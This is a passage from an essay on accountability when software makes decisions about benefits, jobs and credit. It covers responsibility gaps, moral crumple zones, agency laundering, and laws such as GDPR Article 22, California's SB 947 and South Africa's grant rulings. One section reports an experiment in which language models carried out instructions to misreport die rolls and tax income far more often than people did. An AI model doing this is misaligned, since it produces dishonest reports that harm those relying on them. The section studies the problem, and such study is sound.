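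That last finding affects how much weight the preference should carry. If people want a human because they expect fewer mistakes, good evidence that the software makes fewer should change their minds, so their preference is not a separate reason for a human decision. If they would still want a human after seeing the evidence, they care about something else, and an agency should take that seriously even if it does not understand it. Both studies also relied on imagined decisions. The result, or having someone to plead with, may matter much more to a person about to lose her home care than to a volunteer reading a story.

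Preferences matter most when respecting them has little effect on others. For example, a customer who wants to discuss a bill with a person can wait in a longer queue. Preferences matter less when one applicant's choice takes money or time from another, as it would if every older Australian could insist on a two-hour assessment while others were waiting for care. Even then, the people affected can have a say in how the system is designed. The Swiss authority generally does not consider where refugees want to live, and the trial did not seek their consent because it was part of routine placement. But some of GeoMatch's developers have designed a method that considers preferences as well as predicted employment, so using the software does not rule out asking Samir where he wants to live.

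Bansak and colleagues suggest that a refugee who knew nothing about his own circumstances would have reason to prefer the algorithm, because it improves the overall range of employment outcomes. That is a good argument for an agency choosing a system for everyone. But real applicants know something about their circumstances, and the software may lack exactly that information. In the home-care example, an unusual applicant who expects the form to miss her situation would sensibly ask for a person to decide, since her risk of a mistake would fall from 60% to 15%.

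The agency could therefore let applicants choose between staff and the software, and use their choices to find the cases that the software handles badly. Some ordinary applicants would also ask for a person, which would raise their risk of a mistake. If all 100 unusual applicants and 100 ordinary ones asked for a person, there would be about 66 mistakes, compared with 100 if the software decided every case and 150 if staff did. The choice would work less well if the people the software serves worst were too ill or too unsure of themselves to ask.

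## Whether responsibility disappears when a system decides

A benefits agency's software will sometimes refuse people who qualify, however accurate it is. If an official made that mistake, the applicant would know whom to blame. Some philosophers think that when a learning system makes the mistake, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

Suppose Rosa, a cleaner with severe arthritis, meets every condition for a disability benefit but is denied one. Ingrid, who runs the agency, had bought a system from a software firm to clear a backlog. Every month the system retrains itself on recently closed claims. In spring it began to count a gap of more than 60 days between medical appointments against applicants, because many earlier applicants with such gaps had recovered. Nobody chose that rule or noticed it. Rosa's gap lasted 75 days because her clinic had flooded. Viktor, a caseworker with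 80 refusals to confirm that day, confirmed hers.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. People know what a candle normally does, so they control it when they use it normally. Responsibility can't be divided this way if a machine changes its own rules in use, because nobody can write an instruction manual that describes what it will do.

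1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The maker and the user of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has more control over it than they do.
4. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run. But because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and nobody can predict which passengers they will affect.

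The second step fails for a fixed formula. Matthias says that a programmer who writes every instruction can explain how the program works and is responsible for any error, and that other people can check the program. Robodebt's averaging and Origin's payment routines worked this way, so nobody involved could claim that the software had learned something unforeseeable on its own. The Australian aged-care formula is also fixed, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

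The second step is more plausible for the system that refused Rosa, but people can foresee that a system will make mistakes without foreseeing each one. Nobody could have predicted that it would refuse Rosa because of a flood, but Ingrid could have predicted that it would refuse some people wrongly. If it refuses 15,000 people a year and 2% of the refusals are wrong, 300 people lose a benefit they should have had. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. Yet people are often to blame for how they handle a risk, even if they don't know whom it will hurt. A restaurant owner who never checks the fridge is one example, and Ingrid is another if she had nobody check what the system learned each month.

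Ingrid also chose to give up control. Agencies handled benefit claims for decades without learning machines, although Matthias thought society could not realistically do without them. He thought this partly because some work where no expert is available, such as software that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Ingrid could also have told the firm to stop the monthly retraining until somebody had tested each new version.

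Even if Ingrid had tested every version, hired enough caseworkers and set up quick appeals, the 60-day rule might still have gone unnoticed, and it would then be unfair to blame her for Rosa being refused. Someone might still have to compensate Rosa, because liability does not require blame. Matthias mostly discusses the two together, but he points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

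### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a different explanation, describing four barriers to accountability that make people so rarely answer for harm done through computers. She revisited them with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). All four could arise in Rosa's case.

| Barrier | What it makes unclear | What Rosa might encounter |
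|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | The firm built the system, Ingrid bought it and Viktor confirmed the result |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone was at fault | The firm says that all software has errors |
| The computer as scapegoat | Which person should answer | A letter says "the system found you ineligible" |
| Ownership without liability | Why the owner should not have to answer | The firm's contract excludes liability for wrong results |

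None of these barriers depends on a machine that learns, so they explain the cases where the responsibility-gap argument fails. Some are easier for an agency or a legislature to remove than others. A court can refuse to blame the computer, as the tribunal did when Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot's answer, and a law can override a contract that excludes liability. Bugs are a weak excuse when a firm has skipped tests that would have caught them.

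The problem of many hands is harder to deal with, because it can leave nobody clearly to blame even if everyone is honest. Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for harm if they caused it by acting faultily. In Rosa's case, the firm may have assumed that the agency would test each new version, while Ingrid assumed that the firm did so, and Viktor assumed that somebody had. Each contributed to the refusal, but each can call their own part reasonable. Robodebt had the same problem, although several people there had also received explicit warnings.

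An agency can prevent much of this by assigning the work in advance. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in organisations that adopt decision software. Employees usually have no say over whether to use it, yet they remain responsible for the decisions they make with it. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and a digital tool to help organisations map who is responsible for what before they introduce a system. A map of Ingrid's agency would have shown that nobody was responsible for checking what the system had learned, so she would have known to give somebody the job and the time to do it.

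### When the nearest worker takes the blame

If nobody maps out who is responsible for a system's decisions, people may blame whoever was closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a worker as a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the worker protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and ran it.

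Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

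Elish objects that the public story blamed only the operators, though she does not deny that they made the accident worse. Viktor's position is similar. With 80 refusals to confirm in an eight-hour day, he had six minutes for each, and the screen did not show him the 60-day rule. If Ingrid only disciplined him, the system would go on refusing people whose clinics had closed. But he would deserve some blame if Rosa had enclosed a letter about the flood and he had not bothered to open it. How much blame is fair depends on what he could have noticed and changed, and finding that out takes some investigation.

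Ben Green warned that rules requiring human oversight can have the same effect. If the review is as hurried as former employees say it was at naviHealth, the reviewer would be the wrong person for Rosa to blame.

### When an organisation hides behind its system

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe another way of misdirecting blame, which they call "agency laundering". An organisation launders its agency when it uses a system to distance itself from its own choice, so that people who object do not know whom to hold to account. They compare this to money laundering, which hides where money came from.

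Suppose Ingrid wanted to cut spending by 8% and picked this system because in a trial it had refused more people than its rivals. When a journalist asks about the refusals, she replies that the system applies objective criteria. Her answer may be accurate about the software, but it hides the fact that she chose it to increase refusals. If she had ordered her staff to refuse more people, she would have had to defend the order.

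Agency laundering is the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fairly to blame, because an organisation can launder its agency only if it was responsible in the first place. An organisation also has an interest in making laundering look like a gap. When an organisation says that nobody could have foreseen what its software did, it is worth asking who chose the software, what they hoped it would do and what they knew about its errors.

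Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can also help an organisation shift the blame. Suppose the agency's software sends Rosa a letter stating that she would have qualified if she had seen a doctor within 60 days. The statement is true, but it suggests that she could have controlled the outcome and has only herself to blame, when the clinic was closed by flooding. The letter also omits the reason a gap between appointments should count against anybody, which is the part Ingrid ought to defend.

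### Replies to the responsibility gap

Daniel Tigard, a philosopher, denies that there is a responsibility gap. On his view, responsibility covers several practices, which people can adapt to new technology and need not abandon when no single person had full control and foresight. For instance, one can ask people for their reasons without first proving that they deserve blame. Rosa could ask Ingrid why she trusted the system, the firm why it retrained the system without tests, and Viktor what he looked at before confirming, and she could expect each of them to answer.

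This seems right about answering, but it does not show that somebody is always to blame. If Ingrid, the firm and Viktor had all been careful, each could give Rosa a good answer, and she would still have been wrongly refused. Defenders of the gap can say that they mean exactly this case. Tigard's reply does establish that such a gap is narrower than its name suggests, because there can still be explanation and repair when nobody is to blame.

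Another reply is to treat the system as something people run. Lima and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who sees a machine's actions as a collaboration in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what it does, and so remain responsible. This account fits Ingrid well, since she started the system and could have stopped it, but it fits Viktor poorly because he supervised the system only on paper.

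A person or company can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what military robots do. Some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to bear responsibility for accidents. If Ingrid had signed such a statement before the launch, Rosa would know whom to write to, and Ingrid would have had a strong reason to ask for tests.

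But a signature cannot make someone guilty of what another person did. If the firm had hidden a fault from Ingrid, blaming her because she signed would be as unfair as punishing someone who volunteered to be punished for another person's theft. By signing, she can take on duties to explain, repair and prevent harm, and it would be fair to blame her if she neglected them. She also needs the power to carry them out. A director who signs for a system that she may not inspect or switch off takes the blame for failures she has little power to prevent.

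Ingrid may have these duties even if she never signed anything. In the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares a system's developers and users to parents. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, explain and help put things right. Goetze thinks that developers and users are bound to their systems through their professional roles, so they should do the same when a system causes harm, and should replace it if nobody can explain its decisions. The comparison is helpful because it separates taking responsibility from being at fault. It is less apt in one respect, since Ingrid can end her connection to the system by cancelling the contract, which a parent cannot do with a child.

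Some writers would hold the system itself responsible, at least in a limited sense. That would not help Rosa, because the system could not pay her, just as the staffing software could not pay Tom. While her lawyers pursued the system, the people who could change it would be free to carry on as before.

John Danaher, a philosopher who writes on technology and law, accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A person who makes one may live with guilt for years, or pretend to themselves that there was a right answer. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to carry that burden.

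Refusing Rosa was not a tragic choice, since she qualified for the benefit and nobody else had to lose theirs for her to receive it. The argument would apply better if Ingrid had 900 places on a rehabilitation programme and 1,000 people who needed it equally. Leaving the selection to software would spare Viktor from turning away 100 people himself, and that relief is worth something. But a lottery would also spare him, without implying that the 100 needed help less than the others. Somebody also decided to pay for only 900 places, and they should still have to defend that number when software makes the selection. If we welcome gaps in responsibility, an agency can describe an avoidable mistake or a budget cut as a tragedy.

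### Whether delegating a task makes people less honest

These arguments concern who deserves blame after a decision, but experiments suggest that delegation also affects what people are willing to have done on their behalf. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Participants earned one US cent per point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them four extra cents. The researchers randomly assigned them either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, using one of three ways of instructing it.

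| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among the half who did. The likely explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows two, while someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the machine should lie. A setting partway along the dial is harder to classify than a false number, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

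In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, by the participants' own account, and the experiments found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, participants reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person.

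People and language models differed more in how they responded to instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed roughly 25–40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Warnings made the models obey less often, and the most effective was an explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of each user's instructions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which all have successors, so these rates may not apply to the systems an agency would buy today.

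In a benefits agency, Ingrid would be in a similar position to someone with a dial if she told the firm to reduce spending and left the system to work out how. She would never have to write "refuse people whose clinic has closed". Some caseworkers might refuse such an order, but automation removes this obstacle, as it did under Robodebt. That is an argument for keeping people in the process even if they predict no better than the software.

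This comparison has several limits. Participants stood to gain a few cents by cheating, while Ingrid would gain a better budget report at the cost of somebody's income. Cheating on the die-roll task harmed no one except whoever was paying for the study, and thinking about Rosa might make an official more honest. Participants also had no auditors, colleagues or careers to consider. Those who refused to cheat gave up only a small payment, and a caseworker who could lose her job may be more obedient.

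However, earlier research has linked cheating in the die-roll task to misconduct outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport, though that research did not concern delegation. The experiments make it likely that vague goals encourage misconduct, but they do not show how much to expect in an agency. They also did not test people who set a dial for a human assistant, so the problem may lie partly in vague goals, whether a person or a machine receives them. That would fit the pressure that naviHealth's targets put on its case managers.

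### Whom people blame

Agency laundering would be easy if people blamed the machine instead of its owners. Across three studies with 1,153 participants in total, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found in *Blaming Humans and Machines* that people assigned a good deal of blame to both the developers and the users of a harmful system. How much they blamed the system itself depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought so blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

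In the 2022 paper, these three researchers and a fourth had suggested that a system that explains itself might draw blame to itself and away from its developers. The experiments did not support this, since simple explanations did not change how much people blamed anyone. When the explanation revealed discrimination by race or sex, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the system.

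This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people do not readily forget the humans behind a system. But the researchers asked participants directly about developers and users. Rosa has only a letter with the agency's logo and perhaps Viktor's name, and she may never learn that a firm was involved. Other research that Lima and colleagues review offers some evidence that people react less strongly to a biased decision by an algorithm than to one by a human, so an agency could face less anger for the same wrong. None of these studies can show who deserves blame, since the public can be as mistaken about that as it was about the operators at Three Mile Island.

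### What it can mean for accountability to stay with humans

People who say that accountability must stay with humans may mean any of four things, and who would be accountable in Rosa's case depends on which one they mean.

| What must stay with humans | Who should bear it | What Rosa gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Whoever was at fault, if anyone was | An acknowledgement that someone wronged her |
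| The duty to answer | Ingrid, as head of the agency | The reasons for the refusal and a reply to her objections |
| The duty to repair | The agency, which can seek money from the firm | Her benefit, back pay and compensation for any further loss |
| The power to change the system | Viktor for her case, and Ingrid for the 60-day rule | A quick correction that also reaches other people |

Blame is the only one of the four kinds of responsibility that can really disappear, and the one an organisation has least power to assign. An organisation can appoint someone to answer for a system's decisions, but the appointment does not make that person guilty when a decision causes harm. Trying to assign guilt this way creates "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over. It is better to investigate first and accept that nobody may have acted badly.

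The duty to answer should not depend on that finding. Cooper and colleagues point out that an organisation can make people accountable for harm they did not cause, because of their position or their ability to explain it. They adapt a framework by the political scientist Mark Bovens that also requires specifying what people are accountable for, to whom, and what they owe. Ingrid could owe Rosa a written explanation within two weeks, and owe a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman a yearly account of how many refusals were wrong. Rosa can challenge her own refusal, but only someone who sees many cases is likely to discover the 60-day rule.

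Repair needs even less proof of fault. Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable, as makers of hazardous materials can be, and so have to pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. A similar rule for the agency would spare Rosa from having to show which of several organisations made the mistake. The agency and the firm could argue about that after she had been compensated. Under strict liability, firms will charge more or refuse to supply systems for risky decisions, but some of that caution is welcome when the decisions affect people's subsistence. But payment alone would leave the 60-day rule in place, just as cancelling individual debts left Robodebt's formula in use.

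The power to change the system is the easiest to overlook, and the other duties are of little use without it. Viktor needs enough time to read about the flood and the authority to approve the claim. Ingrid needs a contract that lets her see what the system has learned, pause it and restore an earlier version. If the firm will not agree, she should not let the system refuse people, because she would be promising to answer for decisions she cannot correct.

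People must hold these duties and powers before the system starts work, and someone must use them early enough to prevent lasting harm, but a human need not have made the first decision about Rosa. This supports the modest version of the argument against outsourcing, as long as somebody can also change the rule. Once Ingrid learns about the 60-day rule, she should reopen every claim the system has refused because of it since spring, including those of people who never complained.

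## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Viktor, the caseworker, confirmed the decision to refuse Rosa, although he had six minutes for her file and could not see the rule that had counted against her. A law that only forbids software from deciding alone might therefore not help her. Legislators who want a human to decide have to specify how much the human must do and who has to prove that it was done.

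### Article 22 and the credit score

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 starts from the strict version of the argument against outsourcing, and its exceptions come close to the modest version, but it does not require the review to come before the harm.

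The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can try to avoid the rule by saying that its clerk decides, and a credit agency by saying that it only supplies information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second argument after a lender refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, the applicant would have to ask the lender for reasons it did not have, while SCHUFA, which did have them, would owe no explanation.

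This test depends more on what people do with a score than on their formal power to ignore it. If a bank's clerks refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score has determined the outcome. If they read the files and refuse 60, it probably has not. The Court gave no percentage, so lawyers will argue about the cases in between. The same reasoning could apply to the ranking that put Nadia's job application in 60th place, if the employer used it in Europe.

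Two years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the firm had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the firm's interests against the customer's. Houston's teachers had no comparable way to get the information that SAS kept secret.

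This kind of explanation would prompt Rosa to mention the flood at her clinic, but whoever gives it would not have to defend the 60-day rule.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers dismissal and discipline at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), it applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation. An employer's main duties depend on how heavily it relies on that output.

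| How far the employer relies on the software | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primarily | A human must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a notice |
| As a lesser factor | Neither corroboration nor a notice |

The human reviewer can corroborate the software's output with the data behind it, or with other relevant information such as the personnel file, a supervisor's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

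The employer gives the notice when it informs the employee of the dismissal. It must state in plain language that the employer relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the output, whom the employee can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the software used. The employer does not have to disclose the score, hear the employee before the dismissal or reconsider the decision afterwards.

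The law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review points out, so an employer could say that the software only flagged a worker and a manager made the decision. To counter this, the law makes the employer prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But that clause applies once someone has shown that software was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", which leaves out termination, apparently because of a drafting slip. Employers may argue that in dismissal cases the burden of proof stays with the employee. A court could still look for the kind of pattern that mattered in *SCHUFA*. For example, an employer that dismissed 48 of the 50 people its software flagged would find it hard to argue that it did not rely primarily on the software.

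### Marta's 14 missed shifts

Suppose Marta packs orders in a warehouse in California. Software reads the clock-in records and marks her as a chronic absentee because she missed 14 shifts in six months. Nine of them were legally protected leave to care for her father, but the software does not read leave records. The company wants to dismiss her, and Glenn, who works in personnel, has to corroborate the decision.

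What he finds depends on where he looks.

| What went wrong | Glenn rereads the clock-in records | Glenn opens her personnel file | Glenn talks to Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software counted one missed shift twice | He can find it | He may miss it | He may miss it |
| Nine shifts were approved leave | He misses it | He finds it | He finds it |
| Her supervisor agreed to the leave by text but never filed it | He misses it | He misses it | He finds it |

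The law appears to let Glenn choose any of these. National Law Review gives a similar example: a reviewer finds protected leave in the employee's file, and the employer has to drop the software's finding. The law doesn't require the reviewer to open that file. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reported that reviewers must supply their own evidence, but the statute lets them use the software's data "or" other information. If Glenn counts 14 gaps in the clock-in records, he confirms the software's arithmetic but repeats its error.

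A court might decide that this is not corroboration, since the word usually implies support from a separate source. The ban on misleading output helps less, because it applies only when the reviewer has concluded that the output is misleading. Glenn never checked for leave, so he cannot conclude that the output is misleading because of it. The ban therefore restricts the employer less when the review is careless.

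Dismissing Marta for taking protected leave would be illegal even without SB 947, which separately forbids employers to use software to break employment law. The notice may help her discover that she has a claim, but only after she has lost her job. If she asks about her data and learns which 14 dates the software counted, she will recognise the nine she spent with her father. She cannot sue under SB 947 alone, but she can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can order temporary relief. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's pay for a full-time worker on $20 an hour, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

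### What changed between the bills

The weak point in Marta's case entered the law late. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, introduced SB 947 the following year. The versions below come from *CA SB7* (LegiScan, 2025), *SB 947* (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026), *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) and the enacted text.

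| | Vetoed 2025 bill | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review is required if the employer uses the software | As the primary basis | To assist at all | As the primary basis | As the primary basis |
| The reviewer must | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Investigate independently | Corroborate with the same data or other information |
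| If the reviewer cannot confirm the output | No rule | The employer may not use it | The employer may not use it | The employer may not use it |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Covered | Left out |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of data | A copy of 12 months of data | A copy of 12 months of data | A description of the data |

Under the June draft, Glenn would have had to investigate for himself, and rereading the clock-in records would hardly have counted. The enacted law is still stronger than the vetoed 2025 bill in one respect, because that bill did not stop an employer from acting on a result that its reviewer could not confirm.

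The 2025 bill would also have required employers to tell workers about such software at least 30 days before first using it, and to tell job applicants if it would help decide who was hired. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked. McNerney dropped both notice requirements from SB 947. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that a later amendment replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to deactivation, which means closing a gig worker's account.

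The law would do little for several people in the earlier cases, because Nadia is a job applicant, Karim drives as a contractor, and software cuts Priya's hours without dismissing her. The law also exempts some aviation and defence work, and workplaces where a union agreement waives the law and protects workers from "algorithmic management".

SB 947 may not cover the case that the Senate committee cited as exactly the problem to be solved. Ibrahim Diallo's manager was laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then shut off Diallo's pass and accounts, and guards escorted him out while his new manager looked on, unable to stop it. He lost three weeks' pay before anyone worked out why. But the system appears to have acted on the contract's expiry, without scoring or classifying him, and the bill expressly excludes tools that manage identity and access.

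### Platform work, the AI Act and Britain

Karim would be better off under the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, whose rules on algorithms cover self-employed people as well as employees. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. That last protection addresses a complaint from former naviHealth case managers, who said their superiors penalised them for departing from the estimate. California's law gives Glenn no specific protection if he keeps rejecting the software's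 results.

For high-risk uses, which include hiring, dismissal and eligibility for public benefits, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not require a human to make each decision. The maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide protection for most people refused a job or a benefit by an automated decision.

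The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let software alone make significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and bring in a human on request. This is close to the modest version of the argument, except that the person has to ask for a human. The near-ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it could cover a benefit claim like Rosa's. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for an agency to rely on a confirmation like Viktor's.

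### South Africa's social grant

South African campaigners challenged automated decisions under the constitution instead. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no other means. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that rules from 2022 made applications online-only and often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as conclusive. The checks could count any deposit as income, so an applicant who received R700 on behalf of a neighbour without a bank account could be refused the grant.

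In January 2025 the North Gauteng High Court (2025) ruled for the campaigners. It found the online-only system irrational and illegal, and the bank and database checks unlawful, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that brought the case. The number of people receiving the grant had fallen from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, but the rules on who qualified had also changed, so the fall is not a measure of how many people were wrongly refused.

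As with Robodebt, a clerk required to use the same measure of income would have made the same mistake. Gaffley reads the case as requiring governments to monitor such systems, but he does not regard the systems as unlawful in themselves.

Roberts (2026) reports that the government appealed and that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending. The grants agency has contracts with six banks to keep checking applicants' means until July 2027, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

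### Cost, delay and breadth

At the hearing, a lawyer defending the system said that human involvement for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). He conceded that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal. The objection about paralysis is serious if a human must handle every case. Five minutes a month for each of 15 million people would take 1.25 million hours, or more than 8,000 full-time staff, and applicants would wait while the agency hired them. If staff instead spent half an hour on each of 200,000 disputed refusals a month, the agency would need fewer than 700. The argument about appeals is weaker because they were also online-only, so someone without a phone or data could neither apply nor appeal.

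Californian employers objected mainly to the bill's breadth. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the March draft required an investigation regardless of whether software had informed 1% or 99% of a decision. The word "primarily" largely met that objection, but it helps less with routine discipline, where decisions often rest almost entirely on software. If a retailer's software proposes 3,000 warnings for lateness a year, spending half an hour on each would take 1,500 hours, most of a full-time job. Spending two hours on each of 60 dismissals would take only 120 hours. Rereading the clock-in records is a reasonable check on a warning, but the law could have required more before a dismissal without adding much work.

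The employers also feared that disclosing the evidence would expose confidential witnesses, and the final law requires only a description of the employee's own data. This protects a colleague who reported Marta, but it means she may never learn what Glenn looked at. Cities and counties said that union agreements already let staff appeal, and that nobody had given them examples of public employers misusing these tools. Houston's school district is an example from another state.

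Supporters of the bill cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with job applications, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions about workers and a fifth of those said they let it make final decisions alone. A commercial survey can show that the practice exists, but it is poor evidence of how common it is. Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed California's new laws as a breakthrough but said there was "much more to be done" (Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

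### A signature, or a reason to use the system at all

Critics on the other side object that a person can sign a decision without making it. Ben Green's warning about oversight policies applies to a law that requires only a human somewhere in the process, because the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone to approve the software's results. The Amsterdam court that ruled on Uber's dismissals asked for evidence of what the reviewers had done beyond signing. SB 947 does not require such evidence, but a legislature could make employers record how often reviewers reject the software's results, and why. If the record showed that Glenn had rejected none of 200 flags, a labour inspector could reopen 20 of the files.

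The alternative is to make an organisation justify a system before anyone loses a job or benefit because of it. The Assembly committee cited the paper by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, who would require those who build and use predictive systems to show that the systems are not harmful. It also noted that in 2023 California's legislature had endorsed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document. The Blueprint calls for systems to be tested before use, and possibly not used at all, but SB 947 requires no such test. Under the AI Act, by contrast, makers of high-risk systems must check them against the Act's requirements before selling them, though in most cases they assess themselves. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use. The amending law postponed these duties too.

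Testing an algorithm before using it can find errors that individual reviewers miss. Suppose Marta's employer had to compare 500 past absenteeism flags with its leave records, and found that 110 of them concerned people on approved leave. It could connect the two before dismissing anyone, whereas Glenn would have to notice the same mistake 110 times. But no test on old records would reveal that a supervisor had agreed to Marta's leave by text and forgotten to file it, so somebody would still have to ask her.

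A justification can become a formality, just as a signature can. Officials justified Robodebt to Australia's cabinet in a misleading proposal, and the cabinet approved it. An outside body would have been much more likely to stop the scheme if it could read the legal advice, test the formula on old cases and refuse permission.
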